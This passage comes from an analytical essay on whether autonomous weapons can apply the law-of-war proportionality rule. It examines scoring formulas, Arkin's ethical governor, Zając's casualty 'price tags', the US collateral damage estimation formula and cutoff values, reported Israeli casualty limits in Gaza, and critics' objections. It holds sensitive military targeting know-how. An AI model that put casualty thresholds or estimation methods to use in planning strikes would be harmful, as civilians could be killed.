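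The tests can also contradict each other. Suppose attack C has an advantage of 9 and a harm of 3.7, and the system treats advantages of 9 and 10 as similar. A fails the choice-of-target test because C causes less harm, and C fails the minimisation test because its ratio of harm to advantage is 0.41, compared with 0.40 for A. Since an attack must pass every test, the system would approve neither. The 2023 version avoids this by requiring the two advantages to be exactly equal, but a regression model would almost never give two attacks the same score, so the choice-of-target test would rarely apply.

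In the 2023 version, Zurek and colleagues replace the harm score with a score for civilians' welfare, which rises as harm falls. The printed formula counts an attack as proportionate if its military advantage is no greater than p times the welfare score. For the same harm, a greater advantage therefore makes an attack harder to justify. This is probably a slip, since the paper's text describes the rule correctly, but a programmer who copied the formula would reverse the effect that military advantage has under the law.

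The new welfare score can also hide the risk of a disaster, because the paper defines it as inversely proportional to harm. If the score is 1 divided by harm, an option certain to cause a harm of 2 scores 0.5. An option with an even chance of causing a harm of 1 or 100 scores 0.505, the average of 1 and 0.01. The system would therefore rate the second option as slightly better for civilians, although its expected harm is 50.5.

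### What p depends on

The annotators rate harm and advantage separately. Their ratings might imply that one death counts as much as ten cases of trauma, but they don't show how much harm a given advantage can justify. That depends entirely on p, and neither paper says who should choose p or how.

As with hand-set weights, the threshold has meaning only in relation to the harm scores. If another group of annotators scored every harm twice as high, the ratios for A and B would rise to 0.80 and 1.00, and p would have to double to 0.90 to restore the original verdicts. After retraining the model on new ratings, a military would need to check that the scales still matched before it could safely reuse a threshold.

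Doubling p would not help if the scales started at different points. Suppose the annotators who rated A and B used scales from 1 to 10, on which 1 meant no harm or no advantage. Measured from zero, A would have an advantage of 9 and a harm of 3, while B would have an advantage of 3 and a harm of 1. The ratio of harm to advantage would be one third for both, so it would not favor A. A ratio makes sense only if zero means none of what is being measured, and neither paper requires annotators to use such a scale.

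Raising p from 0.45 to 0.50 would make B proportionate. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a study of moral responsibility in teams of people and AI, warns more generally that parameters coded into an AI can make incidental killing more or less acceptable.

A fixed p might also be too rigid. Maathuis (2026) criticises computational tools that treat proportionality as a static threshold, because the assessment changes with time and place. Letting p vary could meet that criticism, but somebody would then have to choose the rule for varying it.

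### Arkin's ethical governor

In 2009 Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology, funded by the US Army, demonstrated an earlier design in a simulated drone. It used neither ratings nor ratios. They called it an "ethical governor", after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. It sat between the software that proposed an attack and the controls that would carry it out, and it could block the attack.

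The governor first checked the attack against a list of prohibitions drawn from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement. Changing the stored laws of war required permission from two people. If the attack violated no prohibition, the governor checked whether the mission's rules required it. It then searched the available weapons and release points for the combination that would cause the least damage while still destroying the target.

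Arkin's team based proportionality on a table with five levels of military necessity and four levels of collateral damage. The table allowed no collateral damage at the lowest level of necessity, low damage at the second, medium damage at the third and fourth, and high damage at the fifth. Since "high" was the top category, the table allowed any attack at the fifth level, however many civilians it would kill. The legal rule of proportionality contains no such exception. The team described the table's entries as purely hypothetical.

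In one simulation, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as cultural property. In another, an enemy convoy stood near a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release point that spared both buildings, although the bomb might kill the people in the taxi. Their possible deaths fell within the damage the table allowed for that mission.

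Zurek and colleagues say their design differs from Arkin's because he concentrates on morality more than law and offers no way to connect his system to methods that learn from data. The difference over law is smaller than this suggests, since many of the prohibitions in Arkin's governor came directly from the laws of war. Learning from data would let a system distinguish far more kinds of harm than Arkin's four-column table does. But anyone can read the table and object to an entry, which would be much harder with a neural network trained on thousands of ratings.

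The computer scientist Noel Sharkey became a prominent critic of the governor. It was also unclear whether the military would use it. Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that researchers who hand in such projects get little or no feedback, but that the US Defense Department was still talking to him.

### Tests of the designs

Zurek has also worked with other colleagues on programs that apply the proportionality rule. *Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Woodcock, Pacholska and colleagues, 2022) presented a model that weighs harm against advantage for decision-support systems, which advise a person instead of acting alone. Later that year, *Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?* (Zurek, Mohajeriparizi, Kwik and colleagues, 2022) reported an experimental verification of a system for controlling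 an autonomous device. A program can pass a test of its legal logic even if the scores it receives are badly wrong, and in 2023 Zurek and colleagues still listed an experiment on how to obtain the scoring function as future work.

Taylor Woodcock helped develop the model for decision support. According to the Asser Institute's *The influence of AI decision support systems on legal assessments* (2023), she concluded that such systems could not at the time make the contextual and value judgements that proportionality requires.

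Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, simulated a person and an AI jointly assessing a cyberattack on an air-defence network in a coastal city. They chose the starting values themselves, including 0.40 for the operator's trust in the AI. The model assumes that military advantage depends partly on how much authority the AI has. When trust collapsed during the simulation, the AI lost authority and the military advantage became negative, even though the target was the same. The result would therefore be a poor guide to whether the attack was lawful.

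In 2026, Maathuis trained a program on a much simpler problem, described in *Q-Learning Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations*. The cases combine three levels of injury, three levels of death, the presence or absence of damage to civilian objects, and three levels of military advantage. An expert rule labels each of the 54 combinations as proportionate or disproportionate. The program guessed the label, gaining 10 points if it matched the rule and losing 10 if it didn't. It learned to match the rule on all 54, 20 of which the rule labels disproportionate.

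Maathuis tested the program on the same 54 cases it had trained on, so its perfect score shows only that it can reproduce proportionality verdicts that people have supplied. The score does not show that the program could judge a new attack. It also does not show that the experts' verdicts are right, because training rewarded the program for agreeing with them.

The experts labelled more cases disproportionate when psychological harm counted. In the Q-learning study, the number rose from 20 to 22, and the program again matched every label. Maathuis used the same 54 combinations in *System Dynamics Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* to simulate how verdicts accumulate over many attacks, but in that study the number rose from 20 to 24. With psychological harm counted, a program that matched every label in one study would disagree with the other study's labels in at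 least two cases.

Other learning methods reproduced the labels less reliably. Maathuis, in *Artificial Immune System for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations*, tried a program modelled on how the body recognises infections. Before tuning, when only physical harm counted, it detected about 22% of the disproportionate cases and wrongly flagged about 38% of the proportionate ones. When psychological harm counted too, those figures were about 50% and 20%. If a weapon relied on such a program, each missed case would be an attack that the experts had judged disproportionate.

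## Casualty limits set by commanders for a mission or a type of target

Winter's team and the annotators would both be building a general scale that a weapon could apply to any attack. A commander planning a single strike only has to decide how much civilian harm that target would justify and give the weapon that figure as a limit. The weapon would then estimate the harm and hold fire if the estimate exceeded the limit.

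Maciek Zając (2023), a philosopher at the Polish Academy of Sciences, defends this approach in *AWS compliance with the ethical principle of proportionality*. He doubts that anyone could write an exact general scale. People might disagree about whether saving Notre Dame cathedral is worth one life or ten, though a thousand seems clearly too many. He would think it insane to insist that saving a life justifies making seven families homeless but not eight. He is also wary of machines that learn from examples, because they would only imitate moral reasoning and because lawyers and ethicists may not be able to supply enough well-judged cases.

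Zając instead divides a proportionality judgement into three tasks that different people can do at different times: estimating the harm, assessing the military advantage, and deciding whether the harm is excessive. He regards estimating the harm as physics rather than ethics, since it mostly means predicting what an explosion will do to its surroundings, and software already helps with it. People would do the other two tasks before sending the weapon out. He writes about ethics rather than law, but starts from the legal wording of the rule.

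### Empty areas and chosen targets

The simplest way to comply is to use autonomous weapons where there are no civilians. Zając thinks this covers most naval combat, almost all air combat, and some fighting in deserts, jungles, polar regions and fortified zones. Commanders could also mark out areas and hours in which they expect no civilians. He would disregard trivial damage, such as a felled tree in a dense forest. Because a machine is expendable, it could also let the enemy shoot first, or be sacrificed to spare bystanders. He argues that autonomous weapons could transform air and naval warfare even if armies accepted no civilian harm from them. This use requires no severity weights, but commanders must be right about who is there, since people live in deserts and jungles and fishing boats work in contested seas.

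If civilians are present, a commander can judge a particular target in advance. For a railway junction, for example, the commander assesses how much its loss would weaken the enemy, decides how much civilian harm that would justify, and sends the weapon with this limit. Zając compares the weapon to a pilot, who often attacks under conditions set by superiors without knowing why the target matters. He adds that a pilot may underestimate the harm because he wants the strike to go ahead, a source of bias that software lacks.

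A limit set by a commander still reflects the commander's bias. Zając himself cites evidence that commanders overrate the advantage of the actions they favour and value their own troops above enemy civilians. A commander with these biases will set the limit too high, and the weapon will apply it as set.

These judgements also go out of date. A railway link will probably matter as much tomorrow as today, but a building at the centre of the enemy's defences may lose its importance within an hour. If the situation changes while the enemy is jamming communications, the weapon will act on outdated instructions. Zając considers this no worse than losing contact with a pilot or a submarine crew, though a pilot out of contact might still notice that the defenders have left the building. Lawyers dispute whether a judgement made before an attack satisfies the treaty.

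### A price tag for each type of equipment

Zając's third method is for targets that nobody has chosen individually. An army might send a weapon to find and destroy tanks, artillery or air defences in one sector of the front. Commanders and their staffs would decide how many civilian deaths could be justified there to destroy each type of equipment, and would revise the figures every few days. Critics call such a figure a "price tag", and Zając adopts the phrase.

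Zając argues that destroying a working tank almost always weakens the enemy to some extent. A tank may be worth much more on a particular day, for example because it blocks the main road of an offensive, but the weapon could not determine this. He would therefore have the tag count the additional value as zero, which in most cases would make the weapon more cautious than a well-informed commander.

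The following invented cases use a tag of two civilian deaths per tank.

| Tank | Deaths a well-informed commander would accept | Expected deaths | Commander's decision | Weapon's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the main road of an offensive | 6 | 4 | Attack | Hold fire |
| Ordinary working tank | 2 | 2 | Attack | Attack |
| Abandoned by its crew | 0 | 2 | Hold fire | Attack |

In the first case the army loses an opportunity, and perhaps some of its soldiers. In the third, two civilians die for almost no military gain. Zając makes an exception for an enemy about to surrender. He also accepts that a weapon may fail to recognise abandoned tanks, and he wants commanders to consider how often this will happen. The tag is therefore cautious only if commanders set it near the lowest value a tagged tank might have. An average value would be too permissive for every tank worth less than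 the average.

A tag also applies to each strike separately, so it does not limit total civilian deaths. With a tag of one, weapons that destroyed 300 tanks could kill 300 civilians without exceeding it. Commanders might notice the total when they revised the figures.

Several lawyers reject casualty limits set in advance. Markus Wagner argues that nobody can determine beforehand the value of destroying a radar at a particular moment. Zając replies that artillery shells and torpedoes also take time to arrive, so every attacker relies on a judgement made at least slightly before the strike. Louise Doswald-Beck says nobody can state that a factory is worth a given number of civilians. Zając agrees that no precise figure exists, but he thinks reasonable people would almost always call a hundred civilian deaths excessive for one tank, and would usually accept one death.

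That leaves the numbers from 2 to 99, and the weapon must be given a single one. Commanders could choose a low number, which fewer people would object to. This would fit the stricter standard of the philosopher and lawyer Adil Haque, who would permit only attacks that are clearly proportionate. Zając believes his methods could also meet that standard.

Daniele Amoroso fears that price tags would turn proportionality into mere counting. He also thinks an assessment should consider which civilians are at risk and give more weight to children's lives. Zając rejects any such ranking because he expects it to encourage attacks on the civilians who rank lowest. He defends rules written in advance by pointing to medical triage and the distribution of COVID vaccines, where few people would want each local doctor to decide by intuition. But specialists write those rules to share out a benefit among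 patients, while a price tag determines how many bystanders an army may kill for its own advantage.

### How the US military estimates casualties

A casualty limit is useful only if somebody can predict the harm. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction to the armed forces, sets out the US procedure for estimating collateral damage. The procedure has five levels, and an analyst stops at the first one that gives a "low" estimate.

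The analyst first draws a hazard area around the target and checks for civilian buildings and other protected objects inside it. If there are any, the analyst considers guided weapons, then particular warheads, and then fuzes that make a bomb explode underground or inside the target. At the first three levels, the edge of the hazard area is where a person standing in the open in a summer-weight uniform would have less than a 10% chance of a serious wound. At the fourth level, the standard is that nearby buildings would have less than a 1% chance of structural damage.

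Only at the fifth level does the analyst estimate how many people the attack will hurt:

Casualties = (affected area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The casualty factor is either 1 or 0.25, depending on the weapon, the distance, and whether people are indoors. Tables list the usual number of people in homes, schools, hospitals and other places by day, at night and during special events. Analysts can replace these figures if they have better intelligence.

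Suppose a target stands beside an office building with three floors of 2,000 square feet each, and half of the building lies within the hazard area, so the affected area is 3,000 square feet. If there are 8 people per 1,000 square feet by day and 2 at night, and the casualty factor is 0.25, the estimate is 6 casualties by day and 1.5 at night, which the analyst rounds up to 2. If the limit is 5 casualties, the analyst would permit the attack only at night.

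The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn against presenting such an estimate as a precise count. The method omits weapon malfunctions, secondary explosions, and people whose presence nobody can predict, such as pedestrians and passengers in passing cars. Zając's tank-hunting weapon would often encounter such people, because tanks use roads, and would have to detect them with its own sensors. The instruction also does not require an estimate for tank cannon and many other direct-fire weapons, so the procedure might not apply to an autonomous vehicle with such a gun.

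Little evidence supports Zając's description of the existing methods as reliable. According to the trade publication Defense Daily, a 2010 Joint Staff study recommended checking the estimates against real casualties. A 2018 follow-up, co-written by Larry Lewis, repeated the recommendation and found that the process had "never been calibrated with real world data".

### The casualty cutoff value

In the office example, the limit of 5 was a casualty cutoff value. The President or the Secretary of Defense could set one for each operation in its rules of engagement, and if they did not, the senior commander for the region could. If an estimate exceeded the value, the command had to send the target to the Secretary or the President for review, unless they had delegated that decision. An estimate at or below the value did not require this review, but the attack still had to comply with the law.

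Cutoff values became common in Operation Inherent Resolve, the US-led campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. According to Defense Daily, a commander whose strike was likely to exceed the value had to appeal to a higher authority, which could be the head of the air operations centre, the regional commander, the Secretary of Defense or the President. Planners considered the importance of the target, the density of the area and the kinds of buildings nearby.

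Reported limits range from zero to thirty expected civilian casualties. Where the limit was zero, any strike expected to cause a civilian casualty needed higher approval. The limit reported for the 2003 invasion of Iraq was thirty.

Official documents show that the United States used these limits before 2011, the year some accounts give for their introduction. The Joint Staff's *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)*, a set of briefing slides from November 2009, already required the President or the Secretary of Defense to approve strikes whose expected effects exceeded predetermined thresholds. The slides do not use the term "cutoff value".

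The estimating method goes back further. An earlier version of the instruction, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), replaced a 2007 manual on estimating damage and casualties and recognised analysts trained since the end of 2005. The thresholds therefore existed by 2009, but the 2003 date depends on later accounts of the Iraq war.

The Pentagon removed the cutoff value from its doctrine in 2018, a change that Defense Daily says attracted little attention. Officials and campaigners for civilian protection later discussed whether to restore it or adopt an alternative without numbers.

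### Reported limits in Gaza

Two press investigations in 2024 reported that the Israeli military had approved limits on civilian deaths in advance during the war in Gaza. In April, Yuval Abraham of +972 Magazine, who had interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers, described Lavender, an AI system that produced lists of suspected militants. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) quotes one of Abraham's sources, who said that the military could kill 20 civilians when bombing anyone who had worn a Hamas uniform in the past year or two, "even without special permission", and that "in practice, the principle of proportionality did not exist". Abraham also reported that the military set a limit of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for junior militants, and on several occasions approved killing more than 100 civilians to kill a senior commander.

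The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an Israeli order issued on 7 October 2023, the day of the Hamas attack, allowed mid-ranking officers to risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. In earlier conflicts with Hamas, the limit had rarely reached 10, according to the newspaper, which interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials.

In reply to the April report, the Israeli military said that it assesses the expected advantage and harm for each target individually, not by category, and does not attack when the harm would be excessive. It acknowledged to the New York Times that its rules had changed after 7 October but said that its methods had remained lawful.

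Two news organisations reported the same figure of 20 from separate investigations, which makes it more credible, although many of the witnesses were anonymous. The military's replies do not rule out that figure, because officers could assess each target individually and still work under a general ceiling. The ceiling alone does not show how many strikes came close to it.

These limits resembled Zając's price tags, but they applied to people of different ranks. Zając proposes tags only for military equipment and wants commanders to judge strikes on chosen targets one by one. In Gaza, people approved the strikes, and decision-support systems helped to find the targets. The reports are therefore evidence of how an army may use such limits, but not of how an autonomous weapon would behave under them.

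### What a casualty count leaves out

The Gaza figures refer to deaths, and press accounts often describe the US cutoff value as a number of deaths too, but the US estimate also includes injuries. In its slides, the Joint Staff asks how many civilians and noncombatants will be "injured or killed", and the 2015 formula counts the injured and the dead in a single total. The formula doesn't account for how much a wound hurts or how long its effects last. The Joint Chiefs of Staff define a serious injury as one that incapacitates a person and requires treatment at a medical facility, with no minimum duration.

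Five serious injuries therefore produce the same total as five deaths. Under the US Department of Transportation's fractions, they would equal only about half a death. A limit that counts only deaths gives injuries no weight, so a strike expected to blind thirty people and kill nobody would be within the limit even if it were zero.

A casualty limit implicitly weights harms by severity. The US method counts a death and an injury equally, while a limit on deaths doesn't count injuries at all. Neither counts lasting mental trauma as a separate harm, and neither includes destroyed homes in the total, although a commander can consider those separately.

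The choice of what to count can determine whether a strike exceeds the limit. In the earlier example of the radio relay, the attack would kill one person, permanently disable two and traumatise ten. Counting only deaths gives 1, while the US method gives 3 if the trauma is left out. If the limit were 2, the strike would be within it on the first count but exceed it on the second.

Zając suggests that rules of engagement could set upper bounds for various kinds of harm. An army might allow up to one death and four injuries per strike, which would avoid having to decide how many injuries equal a death. But the weapon could then carry out a strike expected to cause one death and four severe injuries, yet would have to reject one expected to cause five light injuries and no deaths. Separate limits do not meet the treaty's requirement that an attacker consider the harms in combination.

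A commander who judges a single strike can consider burns, disability and trauma before setting the casualty limit, but the weapon receives only the limit. Suppose the commander accepts three casualties because the people nearby are behind thick walls and will probably suffer only cuts. If those people have moved into the open when the weapon arrives, it may still predict three casualties and attack, even though all three are now likely to die.

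### Whether a ceiling becomes a norm

Dorsey objects that once commanders have a figure for acceptable casualties, they may judge each strike by whether the expected casualties fall below it instead of weighing the harm against the advantage. Psychologists call this tendency to keep later judgements close to an initial number anchoring. Dorsey expects decision-support systems to make the problem worse, because they produce estimates quickly and make them look precise. She presents this as a risk and does not measure how often it happens.

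Zając's reasoning suggests another way a ceiling could become normal. He asks whether killing three enemy soldiers could justify the deaths of two civilians, and answers that it depends partly on the usual ratio in that kind of fighting, so it might be acceptable in fierce urban combat. If commanders reason like this, every strike they approve near the ceiling raises the usual ratio and makes the next one easier to accept.

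Defenders of the US cutoff value can reply that it was a trigger for review, not a legal standard. The Joint Chiefs of Staff state that their methodology does not change any commander's obligations under the law of war. A strike below the value could still be unlawful, and one above it could be lawful if the target was important enough. Graham (2018), in *The Non-combatant Casualty Cut-off Value*, also rejects the claim that using the value is a war crime, because it leaves out the mental element required by the International Criminal Court's statute. That argument addresses only criminal guilt, and commanders could still come to treat the number as permission.

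Whether a cutoff encourages harm depends largely on how high it is. A cutoff of zero is hard to see as encouragement, because it sends every strike expected to hurt a civilian to a higher authority, but a cutoff of 20 lets an officer approve a strike expected to kill 19 people without asking anyone.

The reply is also weaker for an autonomous weapon. Under the US system, a commander still had to weigh each strike below the cutoff. A weapon with a price tag attacks whenever its estimate is within the limit, and nobody considers the particular strike. Zając would let a weapon send its estimate to a commander when communications allow, but he wants price tags mainly for situations where the weapon can't do so.

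## The view that weighing suffering requires human understanding

Many critics reject preset values and limits altogether. They hold that a person has to weigh the suffering an attack will cause, and that no set of figures, however carefully chosen, can replace that person's judgment.

### The easy problem and the hard one

Noel Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, divides proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is choosing the munition and aiming method that will do the least harm to civilians. The US military already had software for this when he wrote. The hard problem is deciding whether to attack at all. Sharkey imagines a strike near a school with 200 children. Software might solve the easy problem by finding a bomb that would kill only 50 of them, but that would not show that the target justified killing 50 children.

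To solve the hard problem, a commander has to compare civilian lives with military advantage and consider whether the strike might set back the campaign by turning local people against the attacker. Sharkey says the list of such questions is endless and calls the result a "human qualitative and subjective decision". He wants accountable commanders to make it, using their experience and awareness of the situation.

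He was answering Arkin, the designer of the ethical governor, who had suggested that robots could calculate proportionality better than people. The governor addressed the easy problem by searching for the least damaging release point. Arkin's team had already settled the hard problem when they filled in a table of permitted damage.

The easy problem can include part of the hard one, because choosing the less harmful weapon may require weighing different kinds of harm. If one bomb would probably kill one person and another would maim four, software must have severity weights to identify the less harmful bomb. It can choose without them only when one option would cause no more harm of any kind than the other.

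*The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Kevin Jon Heller, 2023) quotes an earlier article in which Sharkey argued that no sensing capability would help a robot decide what is proportionate. That is true, since a camera can count the people near a target but no instrument can detect whether the harm to them would be excessive. People can't sense this either and judge it by applying values to the facts, so Sharkey's point shows that a machine would have to get its values from somewhere, which Winter and Zając already accept.

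The philosopher Peter Asaro, whom Heller also quotes, goes further and argues that the values of lives and military objectives are not fixed, and that "in some ways these values are set by the very moral determinations" involved in judging proportionality. If so, Winter's team could not write the values down beforehand, because the values would not exist until somebody weighed a particular attack. Winter, by contrast, cites Newton and May's claim that the core of the rule has stayed the same for generations.

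Both descriptions fit some cases. Most commanders would not bomb a lone fuel tanker in a crowded city centre, and they agree on this before any particular strike. But a commander who decides that four civilian deaths would be too many for a radio relay does so without consulting a set figure. Asaro's argument is strongest in intermediate cases like this, where a weapon would also most need a number.

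### A thermostat in a care home

Sharkey uses a thermostat to illustrate the difference between making a moral decision and carrying it out. The owner of a care home saves money by turning down the heating in winter, and elderly residents get hypothermia. The law then requires the owner to install a thermostat that keeps the rooms at a safe temperature. Nobody would call the thermostat ethical, or unethical if someone later changed the setting, because people made the moral decision when they required the device.

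Sharkey uses the example against Arkin's plan to give robots a form of guilt. In Arkin's design, guilt is a single number that rises with each ethical violation, and the robot relies on people to report violations. When the number reaches a maximum, the robot can no longer fire. Sharkey says "weapons disabler" would be a more neutral name, because "guilt" suggests an awareness of responsibility that the program lacks. He worries that lawmakers and officers will take such words literally.

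The example supports his account of what machines do, but it is a weaker argument against letting them apply the proportionality rule. The thermostat protects the residents better than the owner did, without understanding cold or old age, because one temperature is safe for almost everyone on almost any day and a thermometer measures what matters. The right limit on civilian deaths, however, changes with the target and the state of the battle, and a weapon's software must infer who will die from the shapes and heat its sensors detect. A closer comparison would be a thermostat that had to decide how many residents could go cold to save fuel for a hospital.

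### What happens to judgement when armies count

Dorsey fears that casualty limits anchor commanders' judgement. She thinks this problem begins with the quantification fallacy, her term for the belief that people can turn the moral and legal difficulties of war into measurable inputs.

One of her examples is the Hamlet Evaluation System, which the United States used during the Vietnam War to track its progress in pacifying the countryside. It relied on measures such as enemy presence and government control. Some inputs were subjective, people manipulated the data, and the results did not capture what was happening on the ground. Officials concentrated on what they could measure and treated everything else as irrelevant, an error critics named after Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary for much of the war.

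Dorsey sees the same error in software that estimates civilian harm. Because the estimate looks complete, a commander may forget what the model left out, such as the later effects of a strike. Software that recommends targets or courses of action can narrow a commander's view further if it does not show how many alternatives exist or how it ranked them. She also expects commanders who keep accepting such recommendations to lose the ability to assess an attack themselves. As evidence, she cites a medical study in which doctors became worse at detecting cancer after using AI support.

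She still wants armies to count harm, and recommends that they compare what they predicted before a strike with what they find afterwards. She also recommends that they train commanders on past cases instead of numerical thresholds. She wants commanders to treat proportionality as a last safeguard, after they have taken every feasible precaution. A figure for acceptable deaths can lead them to judge proportionality before they have taken those precautions.

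Her point about omission applies to people as well as software. Gillard found that most of the state practice she examined left out mental harm, with no algorithm involved. A published table of weights would at least make such an omission visible.

The objection about loss of skill is harder to answer. Dorsey writes about software that advises a person, and a weapon acting alone has no commander to mislead. But people still have to choose and revise the weapon's values, and they will do this badly if they have little practice in judging real attacks. An army that delegated most of its strikes might have fewer competent people to set the values each year. The medical study makes this plausible, although detecting a tumour is a very different skill from judging an attack.

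### Whether moral judgement can be written down

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that no program could contain the judgement a soldier needs. As Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) explains, they reason that an autonomous weapon would have to replicate human moral judgement. Because engineers program robots with step-by-step instructions, they would first have to reduce that judgement to an exhaustive list of principles, which the philosophers say no one can do.

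Philosophers support that denial to different degrees. Jonathan Dancy holds that a feature that counts against an act in one situation can count for it in another, so no list of principles could be complete. Others believe in moral principles but accept that people need judgement to apply them. Even John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian like Bentham, wrote that nobody can frame rules of conduct that require no exceptions.

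Cutting the electricity to a district normally harms the people who live there. But if a power line supplies only an electric fence around a camp where the enemy is holding civilians, cutting it may help them escape. A weapon that gave each hour without power a fixed weight would still count the blackout as a harm. A programmer could add an exception for fences, but only after realising why blackouts are usually harmful and why this one is not.

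Following the law may be almost as hard to reduce to instructions. In *LAWS and the Law*, a 2022 article from the US Military Academy at West Point, Kevin Schieman points out that rules come in different kinds, that their words vary in meaning, and that applying them can require reasoning about a whole situation. He concludes that even a modest standard of legal compliance would require an ambitious research agenda, but he does not claim that engineers cannot succeed.

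The weakest step in the argument from codification is now the assumption that programmers would have to give the machine a list of moral principles. A system that learned from human ratings, like the one Kwik and colleagues designed, would not need one. Sharkey made a similar assumption in 2012 when he compared a program to a knitting pattern, in which somebody has to specify every element. Current language models can explain why the fence changes the case, although no programmer wrote them a rule about fences. Only tests can show whether they weigh such cases well.

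A model trained on examples will also produce a score for a case unlike any in its training data, and that score may look as reliable as the others.

The claim that a weapon must replicate human moral judgement is also too broad. It is weak for weapons used where there are no civilians, and stronger for those that search for targets in a town.

### Feeling, understanding and ranking

When critics say that a machine does not know what suffering is, they may mean that it cannot feel suffering, understand it, or correctly rank one harm against another. People often move between these claims without noticing. Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on unlawful killings, wrote that a machine "without morality or mortality" cannot do justice to the gravity of using force, even if it is more accurate than a person. He infers that a machine cannot understand something because it cannot experience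 it. Because he allows that the machine may be more accurate, he leaves open whether its judgments would be wrong.

Robots probably cannot feel pain. Amanda Sharkey (2024), in *Could a robot feel pain?*, distinguishes pain from nociception, the reflex by which nerves respond to damage. Engineers have imitated this reflex in a robot arm that moves away from an object that hits it hard enough and a child-like robot that winces when touched with enough pressure. Scientists judge whether an animal feels pain by looking for signs such as a central nervous system, changes in behaviour and a response to painkillers. Robots meet few of these criteria. Sharkey sees little reason to believe that engineers could build a robot that feels pain, because robots have no nervous systems or living bodies.

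But someone can judge suffering without having felt the harm in question. Amanda Sharkey mentions people with congenital analgesia, a rare genetic disorder that prevents them from feeling pain. A doctor with this disorder could still learn from patients that a deep burn hurts more than a bruise, and how long the pain lasts. The doctor would presumably have known grief and fear, so the example doesn't settle whether someone must have suffered in some way to judge suffering. Commanders also weigh deaths, which none of them has experienced, and injuries such as the loss of a leg, which few of them have had.

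Ranking harms correctly does not require understanding them. The US Department of Transportation's fractions put a severe injury above a moderate one, even when they are just numbers printed on a card. A person who has suffered terribly may still rank harms badly, for example by ignoring the other side's suffering. So evidence that a machine has no feelings is not evidence that its rankings are wrong.

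An officer complies with the proportionality rule by not launching attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm, whether or not the officer feels anything for the civilians. Some critics argue that anyone who kills should bear the psychological burden of having done so, which may be a good reason to keep people involved but does not affect whether the harm is excessive.

To apply the proportionality rule, a weapon would have to rank harms correctly. It would also have to measure how much worse an amputation is than a burn and how both compare with the military advantage, which is what Noel Sharkey calls the hard proportionality problem.

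Whether the rule requires understanding depends on how one reads it. Article 57 places its duty on people, and lawyers judge them by what a reasonable commander would have concluded. If only the conclusion matters, an attack can be lawful whatever process led to it. If the process matters too, somebody must actually have weighed the harm, and a reasonable commander presumably knows what losing a leg means to the person who loses it. The drafters chose a broad word instead of a number, which suggests that they expected people to think about the circumstances of an attack. On both readings, a person who understands suffering sends the weapon out. The readings differ on how closely that person's understanding must connect with the particular strike.

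Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also argue that a weapon that made no mistakes would still be morally objectionable because it could not act for the right reasons. They compare it to a sociopathic soldier. But in a passage that Heller quotes, they accept that reducing civilian deaths from 10,000 to 1,000 might very well override this objection.

### Heller's comparison with real soldiers

Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, describes autonomous weapons much as Noel Sharkey describes the thermostat. He says they decide nothing and only execute the targeting rules that people have given them. But he draws the opposite conclusion from Sharkey, arguing that if people have made the decision to kill, it makes no sense to object that only people can ethically make it.

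Heller mainly objects that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls fear and anger. Human Rights Watch had described a frightened mother running after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. It argued that a person would recognise the mother's fear and the children's game. In Heller's version, the soldier is a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours and recently saw a close friend die. The children are fifteen-year-old boys whose toy guns look real, and there is fighting all around. This soldier can understand a mother's fear but is very likely to misread it.

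Heller would judge a weapon by whether it complies with humanitarian law at least as well as human soldiers do. He cites one estimate that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another that it caused 50% of civilian casualties in Afghanistan. Compassion cannot prevent these deaths, because the soldier believes the victim is an enemy, but better sensors might.

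This is a good answer to the claim that a weapon must have feelings to comply with the law. It works best for the rule against attacking civilians, because investigators can often establish afterwards whether a person killed was a fighter. With proportionality, they can count the dead but cannot establish in the same way whether the number was excessive. Even if a test showed that autonomous weapons kill fewer civilians than soldiers do when attacking the same targets, somebody would still have to decide which attacks were excessive before concluding that the weapons comply better with the proportionality rule.

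Heller concedes that machines will struggle to assess military advantage in complex surroundings, and he rejects Winter's view that people can always express harm and advantage in comparable numbers. But he argues that soldiers have the same difficulty and that there is no reason to believe they handle it any better. He adds that the difficulty hardly arises in some cases. If the target is as important as Osama bin Laden, only massive civilian harm would be excessive. A tiny drone that fires three grams of explosive into one person's forehead should harm no civilians at all.

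Such precision could save many lives by solving Sharkey's easy problem. Nobody has to weigh civilian harm when the expected harm is zero, but in the bin Laden case a programmer would still have to assign a number to "massive".

Like Winter, Heller thinks people who program weapons before a battle make better decisions than soldiers in the middle of it. He cites an estimate that people make almost 95% of their decisions by fast, intuitive thinking, which is prone to bias. Programmers have time for slower, more deliberate thinking. He therefore prefers what the engineer M. L. Cummings calls "meaningful human certification" to human control during an attack. People would choose a lawful target or class of targets and make sure the weapon could carry out the mission at least as well as soldiers could.

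This leaves out a third group, the officers who plan airstrikes from a headquarters. They are also away from the fighting, and they may have a lawyer beside them and hours to think. They are as calm as the programmer and know more about the strike. Evidence about exhausted recruits does not show that a programmer would judge proportionality better than these officers. Heller's argument is more persuasive when the alternative is a decision made under fire.

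### Applying a judgement to a case nobody foresaw

Winter agrees with the critics that human judgement has made the proportionality rule workable, and compares that judgement to the yeast in bread. But he argues that applying a judgement is different from making one, and that a weapon could apply one without understanding proportionality.

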